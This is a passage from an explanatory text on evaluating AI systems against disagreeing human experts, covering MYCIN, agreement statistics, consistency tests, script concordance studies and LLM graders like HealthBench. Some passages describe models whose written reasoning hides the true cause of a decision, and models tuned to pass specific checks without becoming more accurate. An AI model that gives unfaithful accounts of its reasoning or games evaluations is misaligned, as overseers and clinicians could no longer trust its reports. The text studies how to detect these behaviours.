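The calculation assumes that all the judges were equally lenient. If they were not, chance agreement would be slightly lower and kappa slightly higher. *The Problem of Evaluation* gives the prescribers' average score as 0.585, but the score calculated from the published ratings is 0.535. Using 0.585 would lower kappa to 0.16, which would not change the conclusion.

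Letsinger also found that the judges failed to reach a two-thirds majority either way on 53 of 100 prescriptions. Eight judges who approved 53.5% of prescriptions at random would have left about 70 undecided. The judges therefore shared some view of what good treatment was, but only a weak one.

He then looked for a cause of the disagreement that might let him correct the scores. The disagreement was spread fairly evenly across patients and prescribers, so he couldn't remove most of it by setting aside a few confusing patients or eccentric prescribers. It also didn't come from some judges being stricter than others. A few judges agreed with each other more often than average, which may reflect different schools of thought, but these groups accounted for little of the disagreement.

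Some of the disagreement came from judges contradicting themselves. In 15 ratings, a judge rejected a prescription identical to the one he had written, and in another 22, a judge gave different verdicts on identical treatments for the same patient, for a total of 37 out of 800 ratings (4.6%). Letsinger suspected the cause was the drug doses, which appeared on the forms although the judges were supposed to rate only the choice of drugs. Showing judges only what they were meant to rate would have avoided this problem.

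#### The judges as prescribers

The judges had written their own prescriptions, so Letsinger could also score the judges by the same method as MYCIN. When a judge's prescription matched one on the list, the other judges' ratings of it became his score. This was possible for 71 of the 80 prescriptions. The judges' average approval from one another was 69.9%, compared with 65% for MYCIN, and half of the judges scored higher than MYCIN.

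Specialists who had published on meningitis did not reach the 90% approval that MYCIN's developers had once wanted from their program. The 69.9% is probably a little too high. The judges were supposed to write their own prescription before turning the page to see the other ten, but nobody could enforce that order, and the list may have reminded some of them of a drug they had forgotten.

### Comparing the system with the spread among experts

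If experts often disagree with each other, any system will disagree with many of them. Several tests therefore check whether the system agrees with the experts about as much as they agree with one another.

#### Williams' index and the discrepancy ratio

Williams' index, from 1976, divides the system's average agreement with each expert by the experts' average agreement with each other:

Williams' index = average agreement between system and expert / average agreement between two experts

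Suppose a system agrees with three doctors on 70%, 65% and 60% of cases, an average of 65%. The three pairs of doctors agree on 65%, 60% and 55%, an average of 60%. The index is 65 / 60, or 1.08, so the system agrees with the doctors slightly more than they agree among themselves.

Vanbelle and Albert point out that this index does not correct for chance. If each doctor treats 10% of patients and any two doctors agree on 88% of cases, a system that never treats anyone agrees with each doctor on 90%. Its index is 90 / 88, or 1.02, so the system appears to pass.

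The discrepancy ratio, from Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues, in *Discrepancy Ratio*, also takes account of how much the experts disagree. In its simplest form, it compares disagreements instead of agreements:

Discrepancy ratio = average difference between system and expert / average difference between two experts

Comparing the system's disagreement with experts to their disagreement with each other works for measurements as well as yes-or-no answers. If three radiologists measure a tumour at 10, 12 and 14 mm, their measurements differ from each other by an average of 2.7 mm. A system that measures it at 12 mm differs from theirs by an average of 1.3 mm. Dividing 1.3 by 2.7 gives a ratio of about 0.5. A lower ratio is better, and a ratio of 1 means the system differs from the experts as much as they differ from each other.

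Williams' index and the discrepancy ratio can make the same result look very different. If doctors agree with each other on 95% of cases and a system agrees with them on 90%, Williams' index is about 0.95, which seems close to parity. The discrepancy ratio is 10 / 5, or 2, because the system disagrees with the doctors twice as often as they disagree with each other. When experts nearly always agree, the discrepancy ratio is more informative.

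Daks and colleagues report that, on two medical-imaging tasks, their models did better by this measure than the best human experts in the data. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because a system that always answers near the middle of the panel will differ less from each member than the members differ from each other, as the 12 mm measurement did. Its answers are more typical of the panel, but they may or may not be more accurate.

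#### The alternative annotator test

Neither ratio comes with a rule for deciding when a result is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, supply one. They wanted to know when a language model can replace people who annotate data, for instance by rating summaries or marking features of skin lesions. The test needs at least three experts and works like this:

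1. Leave out one expert. For each case, check whether the system or that expert agrees better with the remaining experts.
2. Let f be the share of cases in which the system does at least as well as the expert, and h the share in which the expert does at least as well as the system. Ties count towards both.
3. The system beats this expert if f is greater than h − ε by a statistically significant amount. The margin ε allows for the system being cheaper than a person.
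4. Repeat for every expert, with a correction for making several comparisons. The system passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose the tester leaves out one of three doctors and compares her with a system on 100 cases. They tie on 60, the system does better on 18, and she does better on 22. The system does at least as well as she does on 78 cases (f = 0.78), and she does at least as well as the system on 82 (h = 0.82), so the system is 4 points behind. Allowing for chance and for the three comparisons, the true gap could be as large as 19 points. The system therefore counts as beating her if the margin is 0.2, but not if it is 0.1.

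The choice of margin therefore decides many results. When Calderon and colleagues varied it, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with a margin above 0.3, and almost none passed below 0.05. They suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts and 0.1 when they are untrained workers recruited online, since experts cost more and are more reliable. That makes sense for labelling data, where the aim is to save money. For medical decisions it is backwards, because it would give the system the most leeway where mistakes do the most harm. Calderon and colleagues do allow researchers to consider how serious mistakes would be when setting the margin.

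*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a newer version. It repeatedly draws a random sample of cases with three human answers to each, replaces one of the three with the model's answer, and measures how much the panel's agreement changes. By default, the model passes if the panel's disagreement rises by no more than 10%, with allowance for chance. If agreement among the humans is 0.60 on a kappa-like scale, disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so the panel's agreement has to stay above 0.56 when the model replaces a human. Unlike the older test, this one doesn't need the same experts to judge every case.

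With a standard prompt, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. Choosing the best prompt for each model raised this to 47%. One of the 20 datasets had known correct answers, which allowed a check on the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

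About 100 cases were usually enough. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because in simulations a model that answered at random began to pass once agreement fell below 0.1. The MYCIN evaluation would have met neither condition, since it had only ten cases and its judges' kappa was about 0.18.

A pass also means agreement with the panel as a whole. In another simulation, the panel had a larger and a smaller group with different views, and a model that always matched the larger group's views usually passed. If a hospital wants a system that reflects two schools of thought, it should test the system against each group separately.

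#### Splitting the results by how far experts agree

Two systems with the same overall score can make quite different mistakes. Suppose experts are unanimous on 60 cases out of 100 and split on the other 40, where the tester uses the majority answer:

| | Correct on 60 unanimous cases | Correct on 40 split cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 57 | 20 | 77% |
| System B | 48 | 29 | 77% |

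System B contradicted every expert 12 times, and System A only 3 times. System A's errors on the split cases are less serious, because at least one expert also disagreed with the majority in each case, so its answers may have been reasonable. *The Evaluation Gap in Medicine, AI and LLMs* discusses this problem.

 This 2026 paper recommends reporting a system's results separately for each level of expert agreement, above all when its overall score is below 80%.

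### Non-inferiority and the number of ratings

A small study may find no significant difference between a system and the experts because it had too few cases to detect one, so this result does not show that they are equally good. To claim that a system is good enough, the tester has to show non-inferiority, meaning that the system is not worse than the experts by more than a margin fixed beforehand. She calculates a confidence interval for the system's score minus the experts' score. With a margin of 10 points, the whole interval has to lie above −10.

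Medical trials of AI already use this design. Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2022) describes a blinded randomised trial that compared an AI system with sonographers at measuring how well the heart pumps. The researchers planned the trial to show non-inferiority, and the system did better than the sonographers.

The number of ratings depends mostly on the margin. If the system and the experts both have a true approval rate of a, and the margin is m, the number needed for each is roughly:

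n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × a × (1 − a) / m²

The 1.96 sets the usual limit on false positives, a 2.5% chance of passing a system that is worse by the full margin. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of passing a system that is as good as the experts. With 60% approval and a margin of 10 points:

n = 7.84 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.01 = 376

The tester needs about 376 ratings of the system's answers and 376 of the experts'. Halving the margin from 10 points to 5 quadruples both numbers, to about 1,500 each.

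These figures assume independent ratings, but eight judges who rate the same prescription partly repeat each other. The usual correction multiplies the required number of ratings by 1 + (k − 1) × r, where k is the number of judges per case and r is the correlation between their ratings. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, 1999) explains that kappa equals this correlation when all judges have the same approval rate. With the value of 0.18 from MYCIN's judges, the multiplier is 1 + 7 × 0.18, or 2.26. The tester then needs about 850 ratings for each side, which eight judges could provide by rating 106 cases. Each MYCIN prescriber had 80 ratings from 10 cases.

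By the same rough calculation, the 95% interval for MYCIN's score minus the best faculty specialist's runs from about −20 to +25 points, so the study could not rule out that MYCIN was 10 points worse. The true interval is probably somewhat narrower, because MYCIN and the specialists answered the same cases and a hard case tends to lower everyone's score.

The best way to split a budget between more cases and more judges per case depends on what the tester wants to measure. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* found that around 1,000 ratings in total can give reproducible results if the tester divides them well between cases and judges. According to The Decoder, comparing a system with the majority answer works best with many cases and a few judges for each. Measuring the full spread of opinion takes fewer cases and many more judges for each.

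Careless judging makes non-inferiority easier to show. If judges rated prescriptions by tossing a coin, every prescriber would score about 50%, and with enough ratings, any system would pass. A tester can guard against this by including someone expected to do badly, like the medical student in the MYCIN study.

### Weighting disagreements by severity

Percent agreement and ordinary kappa count every disagreement equally. For a decision with a threshold, the tester can do better by working out what each disagreement costs. With p, B and H as in the threshold formula, the cost of choosing the wrong action is the difference between the two actions' expected values:

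Cost = p × B − (1 − p) × H, ignoring any minus sign

With B = 9 and H = 1, which give a threshold of 10%, the costs are:

| Chance of infection | Experts | System | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Do not treat | Treat | 0.9 |
| 9% | Do not treat | Treat | 0.1 |
| 11% | Treat | Do not treat | 0.1 |
| 60% | Treat | Do not treat | 5.0 |

Suppose two systems each agree with the experts on 95% of 1,000 patients. The first system's 50 errors are all on patients with an 11% chance of infection, for a total loss of 5. The second system leaves 50 patients untreated who each have a 60% chance of infection, for a total loss of 250.

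The usual weights in weighted kappa would not distinguish between these systems. The weights depend only on how far apart two answers are, so an unnecessary prescription and a missed infection count as equally bad. The cost formula distinguishes between the systems, but the experts have to record their probability estimates as well as their decisions, and someone has to supply B and H.

#### Rare, dangerous errors

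Even a weighted total can hide a dangerous error, because one untreated patient with a 60% chance of infection adds as much to it as 50 borderline disagreements. Doctors and patients may not consider the two equally bad. The tester should therefore count the most dangerous errors separately and set a limit on them.

Yu and colleagues reported how often each prescriber failed to cover a treatable infection. Seven of the 100 prescriptions failed in this way, and five of those involved a patient with tuberculous meningitis who received ineffective drugs or none. Without that patient, the study might have found only two failures, and the student would have looked much safer.

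If a system makes no dangerous errors in n cases, the true rate of such errors could be as high as about 3 / n, at 95% confidence. For 300 cases, that is 1%. The approximation is poor for very small samples. MYCIN made no dangerous errors in ten cases, for which the exact limit is 26%.

### Fixing the pass mark beforehand

A tester who has already seen the results can usually find a measure that the system passes. She could report percent agreement instead of kappa, drop the cases where experts disagreed, or raise the margin from 0.1 to 0.2. None of these choices is dishonest in itself, so the only good protection is to make them before anyone sees the scores.

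An absolute pass mark is risky, as MYCIN's 90% target showed. A mark set relative to the human baseline avoids this problem. For example, a hospital might require a system's approval rate to be no more than 10 points below that of its specialists, with the same judges assessing both on the same cases. It might also require the system to make no dangerous errors in 300 cases chosen to provoke them. Each new version should be compared with people. If it only had to come within 10 points of the previous version, three updates could lower approval from 60% to 30% without any version failing.

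The hospital must also choose the margin on medical grounds, since statistics can determine only how many ratings a given margin requires. Ten points may be acceptable for choosing between two similar antibiotics but far too many for deciding whether to give an antibiotic at all. The plan should also say what happens if the judges barely agree with each other. If kappa is near zero, the tester should call the result inconclusive and write a clearer standard before testing again.

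## Testing consistency and reasons, not only answers

A system that passes has matched the experts on the test cases, but a hospital will use it on other patients. Many different rules give the same answers on any one set of cases. Suppose the doctors at one hospital order a blood culture for nearly every patient they suspect of having a serious infection. A system that recommends antibiotics whenever it finds such an order in the record would match the specialists almost perfectly on that hospital's cases. At a clinic with no laboratory, where doctors order no cultures, it would never recommend antibiotics. Testing it on another thousand cases from the first hospital wouldn't reveal the fault, because the shortcut works on those too.

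A tester can look for such faults by checking whether a system's answers to related cases are consistent and by finding out which facts in a case change the system's answer.

### Consistency tests

A consistency test needs no expert answer. If a system puts a patient's chance of infection at 30%, and then at 60% when the tester rewords the same notes, at least one answer is wrong, even if nobody knows which. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed this approach for models that outperform the people judging them. These are the main tests, each with an example of a failure:

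| Test | What the tester presents | Answers that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice after rewording | "90% survive the operation", then "10% die from the operation" | Operate, then don't operate |
| No cyclic preferences | Surgery or drugs? Drugs or waiting? Waiting or surgery? | Surgery, drugs, waiting |
| No dominated option | Two drugs with the same price and cure rate, one of which causes more rashes | The drug that causes more rashes |
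| Right direction of change | The same feverish patient, without and then with a recent organ transplant | A lower chance of infection after the transplant |
| Bayes' rule | A patient before and after a blood test of known accuracy | 10% before, 80% after (worked out below) |
| Calibration | All the patients to whom the system gave a 20% chance of infection | Only 5% of them were infected |

Calibration is the exception in this list, because the tester has to know which patients turned out to be infected.

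Bayes' rule gives the amount a probability should change when new evidence arrives. Suppose a system gives a patient a 10% chance of infection before a blood test, and the test is positive in 80% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people. Out of 1,000 such patients, 100 are infected, and 80 of those test positive. Of the 900 uninfected patients, 180 also test positive. The chance of infection is therefore 80 / 260, or 31%, after a positive result and 20 / 740, or 2.7%, after a negative one. A system that jumps to 80% after a positive result is giving the share of infected people who test positive instead of the share of people with positive tests who are infected.

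The tester can check these answers without knowing how accurate the blood test is. The two later probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, have to average to the earlier one: 0.26 × 31% + 0.74 × 2.7% = 10%.

#### Measuring an inconsistency

Suppose a system assigns a 30% chance to a patient being infected and an 80% chance to her not being infected. If it would bet at those probabilities, someone could sell it a ticket for $0.30 that pays $1 if she is infected and another for $0.80 that pays $1 if she isn't. The seller collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever the diagnosis. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using the size of the best Dutch book as a score. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book is possible if and only if the probabilities break a rule of probability, so a single search over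 possible bets checks every rule at once.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a related score. If a is the probability that a model gives to an event and b is the probability it gives to the opposite, the score is:

Violation = −2 × ln(√(a × (1 − b)) + √((1 − a) × b))

If a model gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance, its answers score 0.01. This is the smallest score that Paleka and colleagues count as a failure, because a model's answers vary a little from one attempt to the next. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss the required total of 100% by ten points, but they score 0.057. The higher score is sensible because these answers imply that the opposite event has a chance of either 11% or 1%, and a doctor with a 10% threshold for treatment would treat at 11% but not at 1%.

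Preferences can contradict each other in a similar way. Suppose a system has $10 to spend on swabs and test kits. When swabs cost $1 and kits cost $2, it buys 2 swabs and 4 kits. When the prices are swapped, it buys 4 swabs and 2 kits. Each time, it could have bought the other combination for $8, so it has preferred each combination to the other. An index by the economist Sydney Afriat gives these choices a score of 0.8 ($8 divided by $10), where 1 means no contradiction.

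### How language models do on these tests

*STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) divided economic rationality into 64 elements, from arithmetic to games between several players, and tested 14 models on most of them. GPT-4 Turbo did best, but it was no better than random guessing at finding the best response to another player's move. *STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to supply and demand and tested 27 models. OpenAI's o1-preview did best on every element, while most other large models did badly on at least a few.

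*STEER* also records whether a model that solves a hard problem can solve the simpler problems that the hard one depends on. If the model can't, its success may depend on how the question was worded, much as the hospital system's success depended on the blood cultures.

More recent evidence suggests that models are more consistent when they reason before answering. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested four axioms of expected utility theory:

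- Completeness: the model can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: its preferences contain no cycles.
- Continuity: if one result is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. The standard gamble relies on this.
- Independence: adding the same extra possibility to both options doesn't reverse the choice.

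In every model family that Tak and colleagues tried, models that wrote out their reasoning first complied more often. Telling a model to feel an emotion lowered its compliance only slightly but could change its choices a great deal. Without an emotional prompt, the small model Qwen3-4B chose between a gamble and a sure payment almost exactly by expected value. When told to be mildly afraid, it refused nearly every gamble, however favourable. A tester should include calm and frightened versions of the same case, even though a frightened patient's message isn't an instruction to feel fear.

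Telling a model to answer as an expert can also make it less consistent. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment by Wen in which models made contradictory choices considerably more often on budget problems like the one with the swabs when given roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert". Developers often use such prompts, so the tester should run the same cases with and without the role.

Good average performance doesn't rule out rare, severe contradictions. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any human. They rotated or mirrored 200,000 chess positions without pawns, which makes no difference to who should win. On a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of positions. In the worst example they show, the estimated chance of winning changed by 69 percentage points. A targeted search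 found up to nine times as many such failures as random sampling did. They also found that GPT-3.5 sometimes granted a defendant bail only after they had added a felony to his record.

#### What a good consistency score is worth

Consistent forecasters tend to be accurate. When Paleka and colleagues tested 2024 models, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was above 0.9 for some checks, though other checks revealed little about accuracy. They then built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to make them consistent. It did better on the checks it had adjusted for, but not on others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. Andrews describes a 2025 experiment by Chandak and colleagues in which training a model on what later happened also made it more consistent, although the training didn't aim at consistency. Improving a model's knowledge seems more likely to make it consistent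 than the reverse. Since a model can be adjusted to pass particular checks without becoming more accurate, a tester should keep some of the checks secret from the developer.

Andrews also stresses that a perfectly consistent system can have terrible beliefs and values, like the physician who blames all fevers on bad air.

Calibration tests catch false beliefs, and models have often done poorly on them. According to *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, models usually gave confidence scores between 80 and 100 out of 100, and smaller models' scores stayed high whether or not their answers were right. If a system gives 90% confidence on each of 100 cases but gets only 70 right, a doctor who trusts that figure will skip checks she should make. A hospital can sometimes correct this without changing the model by treating a stated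 90% as 70%, but only while its patients resemble those in the test.

### Script concordance tests

Medical schools use script concordance tests to assess how well a student adjusts a belief when new information arrives. The student reads a short case with a suggested diagnosis or treatment, then a new finding, and rates how the finding changes the suggestion's likelihood or merit, usually on a scale from −2 (much lower) to +2 (much higher). *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) gives guidelines for writing these tests, which suit ambiguous cases where good doctors may disagree.

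A panel of experts answers the same questions, and each answer earns credit according to how many of them chose it:

Credit = panel members who chose this answer / panel members who chose the most popular answer

Suppose a 70-year-old man has become short of breath, and the suggested diagnosis is a blood clot in the lung. The new finding is that he had a hip replacement two weeks ago. Ten specialists answer as follows:

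| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Credit | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.5 |

A student who answers +1 gets full credit, and one who answers +2 gets half. The student's score is the average credit over all the questions, as a percentage. Nobody should expect 100%, because the experts disagree. On this question, the ten specialists would average 0.77.

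Scores rise with experience. Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009) gave a test to 155 people in *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*. Students averaged 51.6, doctors training in the specialty 71.2, and qualified radiation oncologists 76.7. The researchers cut the test from 90 questions to 70 after seeing the answers, which may have exaggerated the differences between the groups.

#### The 2025 study of language models

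In 2025, Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues published a script concordance study of ten language models in *NEJM AI*. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises it. The 750 questions came from ten sets used in different countries and specialties, and the human comparison groups had 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending (fully qualified) physicians. These were some of the models' scores:

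| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The reasoning models matched or beat the students on several of the sets, but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. They chose −2 and +2 too often. Education News Canada (2025) reports that they also often failed to recognise that a new finding was irrelevant. This mistake loses a lot of credit on a script concordance test. If nine out of ten specialists answer 0 and the other answers +1, a model that answers +1 gets only 0.11 credit.

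PcMED Project suggests that training models to reason step by step may make them less flexible. The scores are mixed evidence for this, because GPT-4o, which has no such training, beat three of the reasoning models but lost to o3. The overconfidence is compatible with the finding by Tak and colleagues that reasoning makes models more consistent. A system that treats a weak clue as strong evidence can raise a probability from 10% to 60%, adjust its other estimates to fit, and still pass every test of coherence.

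The scoring method may account for some of the gap. The scale has no fixed meaning, so two doctors can choose +1 and +2 to express the same judgement, and a cautious student who avoids the ends of the scale will often match the panel's most common answer. Asking for a percentage before and after the finding would distinguish bad reasoning from a tendency to choose extreme ratings. The panel could also be wrong, and the test would not detect the error.

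All the models in the table are now several generations old. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a 2026 study of 21 models that found a related weakness. The models were getting better at naming the diagnosis when they had full information, but still did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses when information was missing. Listing possible diagnoses is a different skill from adjusting a belief, so it is still unclear how far current models overreact to new findings.

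### Right answers for wrong reasons

If the experts have written down the rule behind their decisions, a tester can check whether the system follows each part of it. Steging, Renooij and Verheij did this with Dutch tort law, which says when someone has to pay for damage she caused, in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021). They reduced the law to five conditions that depend on ten yes-or-no facts, which makes 1,024 possible cases. One condition, imputability, requires that the act be attributable to the person because of fault, statute or common opinion.

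Small neural networks trained on 500 cases were right 98% to 99% of the time on ordinary test cases, half of which involved a duty to pay. A second test isolated imputability, using 128 cases that met all the other conditions. The act was imputable in 112 of these, so the person had to pay, and was not imputable in the other 16.

The networks with three hidden layers got about 91% of these cases right, but answering "pay" every time would get 87.5%. They made no mistakes when the act was imputable, so all their errors were among the other 16 cases. An accuracy of 91% means about 11 errors, or roughly two-thirds of those 16. Steging and colleagues put that error rate at 87.5%, which doesn't fit their accuracy figure. At either error rate, the networks largely failed to apply a condition that the law requires.

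The ordinary test could hardly have caught this. Of the 1,024 possible cases, 912 involve no duty to pay, and only 16 of those fail on imputability alone. In a test where half the cases involve no duty, such cases make up less than 1% of the total, so a network could get all of them wrong and still score 99%.

The same design works for a medical system if experts can say which facts ought to matter. To test whether a system takes account of allergies, the tester writes cases in which everything favours penicillin, then adds a severe penicillin allergy to half of them. A system that still prescribes penicillin in the allergy cases has ignored the allergy, even if it does well overall. The method is harder to use where experts can't list the conditions. Steging and colleagues also tried it only on small networks and artificial cases.

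#### Replacing the correct option

On multiple-choice exams, a model can take another shortcut by picking the option that looks most familiar without working out the answer. To check for this, a tester can replace the correct option in a medical question with "none of the above". If the remaining three options are all drugs that are wrong for the patient, a model that has worked out the treatment will choose "none of the above", while a model that was matching the symptoms to a familiar drug name will choose one of the three.

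Ruling out every option is harder than recognising a good one, so a lower score on the altered questions doesn't prove that the system used a shortcut. Doctors should therefore check that the remaining options are wrong, and take the altered test themselves to provide a human baseline.

In *STEER-ME*, Raman and colleagues found that models frequently used the answer choices to reach the correct response instead of deriving it. Some models solved a simpler problem than the one in the question and chose the answer to that. Patients do not come with a list of possible treatments to choose from, so scores that depend on the answer choices are weak evidence of how a system will do in a clinic.

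#### Whether the stated reasoning is the real reason

Many models now write out their reasoning, but it may leave out what made the difference to their answer. Suppose a tester adds a sentence to a case saying that the patient's mother, a surgeon at the hospital, wants antibiotics. The system switches from "do not treat" to "treat" and gives the patient's slight fever as the reason. If the switch happens again when the tester reruns both versions, the fever can't explain it, because the fever was in both.

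Some evidence suggests that models' explanations are incomplete in this way. Andrews describes 2026 work by Yamin and colleagues, who asked models for probabilities as well as decisions and found that the probabilities did not fully account for the decisions. If a system gives two similar patients a 5% chance of infection but treats only one of them, something other than that estimate is affecting its decision.

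In one experiment, Tak and colleagues could be surer what caused the model's behavior because they had introduced the cause themselves. They made Qwen3-4B "afraid" by adding numbers to its internal calculations, without changing the prompt. The model's reasoning took on a fearful tone and sometimes justified avoiding the gamble. Someone reading that reasoning would have seen that the model was treating the choice as frightening, but not that the researchers had altered its calculations.

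*Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in science, describes an analysis of DeepSeek R1's answers to clinical questions. Answers with fewer than 5,000 characters of reasoning were much more likely to be correct, while longer reasoning often showed uncertainty or defended a wrong conclusion after the fact. The length may not cause the errors, since hard cases lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

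*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) proposes that experts grade a model's written explanations. This is useful because a false explanation can mislead a doctor even when the recommendation is right. But to learn what drives the recommendation, the tester has to change the facts of the case and see whether the recommendation changes.

### What experts do and what they endorse

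Experts fail some of these tests too. In a 1982 experiment, Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker and two colleagues asked doctors to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. The doctors chose surgery less often when they read that 10% of patients die from the operation than when they read that 90% survive it. The specialists who judged MYCIN sometimes gave different verdicts on identical treatments for the same patient.

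A tester who finds such contradictions has to decide whether the system should copy what experts do or follow what they would endorse after thinking it over. *STEER* similarly lets users choose whether to reward a model for being rational or for reproducing human biases. Reproducing biases makes sense when a model stands in for people in a psychology experiment, but is harder to defend when it recommends operations.

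One argument for copying what experts do in practice is that they know more than they can explain. A nurse may be right to call a doctor because a patient "doesn't look right," even if she can't name the sign that worried her. Apparent inconsistency may also be a response to information that the tester overlooked. When a colleague says that 10% of patients die, rather than that 90% survive, she may be hinting that this patient is a poor candidate. Practice also leaves a record that anyone can check, whereas experts risk nothing when they give opinions on reflection, and those opinions may depend on how the interviewer led the discussion.

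The argument for endorsement is that experts would not defend much of what they do. A doctor who prescribes more antibiotics at the end of a long shift doesn't believe that evening patients are more likely to need them. If she treats at a 5% chance of infection to avoid complaints, she may admit that a 10% threshold would be better for her patients. A system that copies her decisions will repeat these habits with every patient, without fatigue or complaints as an excuse.

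Endorsement also fits the definition of an expert standard better, because that definition is based on what competent people would judge rational, which can differ from what they do when busy. But using endorsement does not mean replacing experts' judgement with the axioms of expected utility. Many people prefer a known risk to an unknown one, even when the average payoff is the same, and Tak and colleagues found the same preference in Qwen3-4B. The usual axioms rule out this preference, but a doctor might choose a drug that works for half of patients over a new one whose success rate nobody knows, and stand by her choice after hearing that it violates the axioms. Andrews accepts that such caution may be reasonable and describes weaker axioms that allow it.

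A tester can start from the decisions experts actually make. When an expert's decisions conflict, the tester shows her both cases side by side and asks whether any difference between them justifies the different choices. If she names one, the system should respond to it too. If she can't, she says which decision she would keep, and the tester asks again a few weeks later, with the cases in the opposite order, to check whether her answer was only a reaction to the question. Other experts should do the same independently. If they settle on the same decision, it replaces the conflicting ones in the reference standard, and a system that repeats the original contradiction gets no credit for agreeing with the experts.

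## Using automated graders in place of experts

Checking answers by hand takes experts a lot of time. Each GDPval comparison took more than an hour, which added up to roughly 2,000 hours or more for every model. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a review costs about $86 when an expert sees a task for the first time. Few developers can pay for that every time they change a system, so many use an automated grader, a model that scores answers in place of experts.

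### How a grader works

Most medical graders work through a rubric one criterion at a time. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical test from Alibaba, describe a typical arrangement:

1. A program sends the grader the case, the system's answer and one criterion, such as "tells the patient to call an ambulance if the chest pain returns".
2. The grader replies with a short explanation and a decision, "true" if the answer meets the criterion and "false" if it doesn't. The program counts a garbled reply as "false".
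3. The program repeats this for every other criterion and adds up the results.

With this arrangement, physicians decide what a good answer contains, and the grader only checks whether it is there. A doctor who doubts a score can also look up the decision that caused it. GDPval's grader has a harder task, because it must itself judge which of two whole pieces of work is better.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench is the best-known test that uses a grader in this way. According to Zheng and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. Language models generated most of the conversations.

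Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. An answer gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. The answer's score is the total for the criteria it meets, divided by the most points it could have earned.

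Suppose a rubric has criteria worth 7, 5 and 3 points, and one worth −8 for recommending the double dose. An answer can earn at most 15 points. An answer that meets only the first two criteria scores 12 / 15, or 80%. If it recommends the double dose as well, it scores 4 / 15, or 27%. The Hyperscribe rubrics had only positive weights, so an error could not subtract points.

Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench to check the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. In September 2026, they submitted 3,611 of HealthBench's questions to Google and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the benchmark's usual grader, score the overviews. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. Where a rubric listed a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews made it. The grading required 41,180 decisions, far more than the researchers could have made by hand, and none of their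 coders had clinical training.

#### Testing the grader against physicians

OpenAI checked whether GPT-4.1 grades as physicians do by having physicians make some of the same judgements. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the data, which contain 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged whether an answer met a given criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

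OpenAI measured agreement by macro-F1, which gives "met" and "not met" equal importance even when one is much more common. For two graders who judge the same answers:

F1 for "met" = 2 × both say met / (2 × both say met + disagreements)

F1 for "not met" = 2 × both say not met / (2 × both say not met + disagreements)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for passes and fails. Suppose experts and a grader each pass or fail 200 answers. Both pass 142, both fail 30, and they disagree on 28. The F1 scores are 284 / 312 = 0.91 for passes and 60 / 88 = 0.68 for fails, so macro-F1 is 0.80. The experts passed 148 of the answers, so a grader that passed everything would agree with them 74% of the time. But its F1 for fails would be zero, and its macro-F1 would be 0.43.

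OpenAI reported a macro-F1 of 0.709 between GPT-4.1 and the physicians. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on 3,000 randomly selected physician-graded examples and got 0.707. The macro-F1 between physicians was 0.681.

#### Why this does not make the grader better than a physician

The difference between macro-F1 scores of 0.707 and 0.681 is small. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. If the grader marked criteria as met at the same rate, it would agree with the physicians on about 79% of decisions at 0.707 and about 77% at 0.681.

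A grader could do much better than that without having better judgment than the physicians. When two physicians disagree, the grader must match one of them. If it also matched them whenever they agreed, its agreement with individual physicians would be 77.5% plus half of 22.5%, or about 89%.

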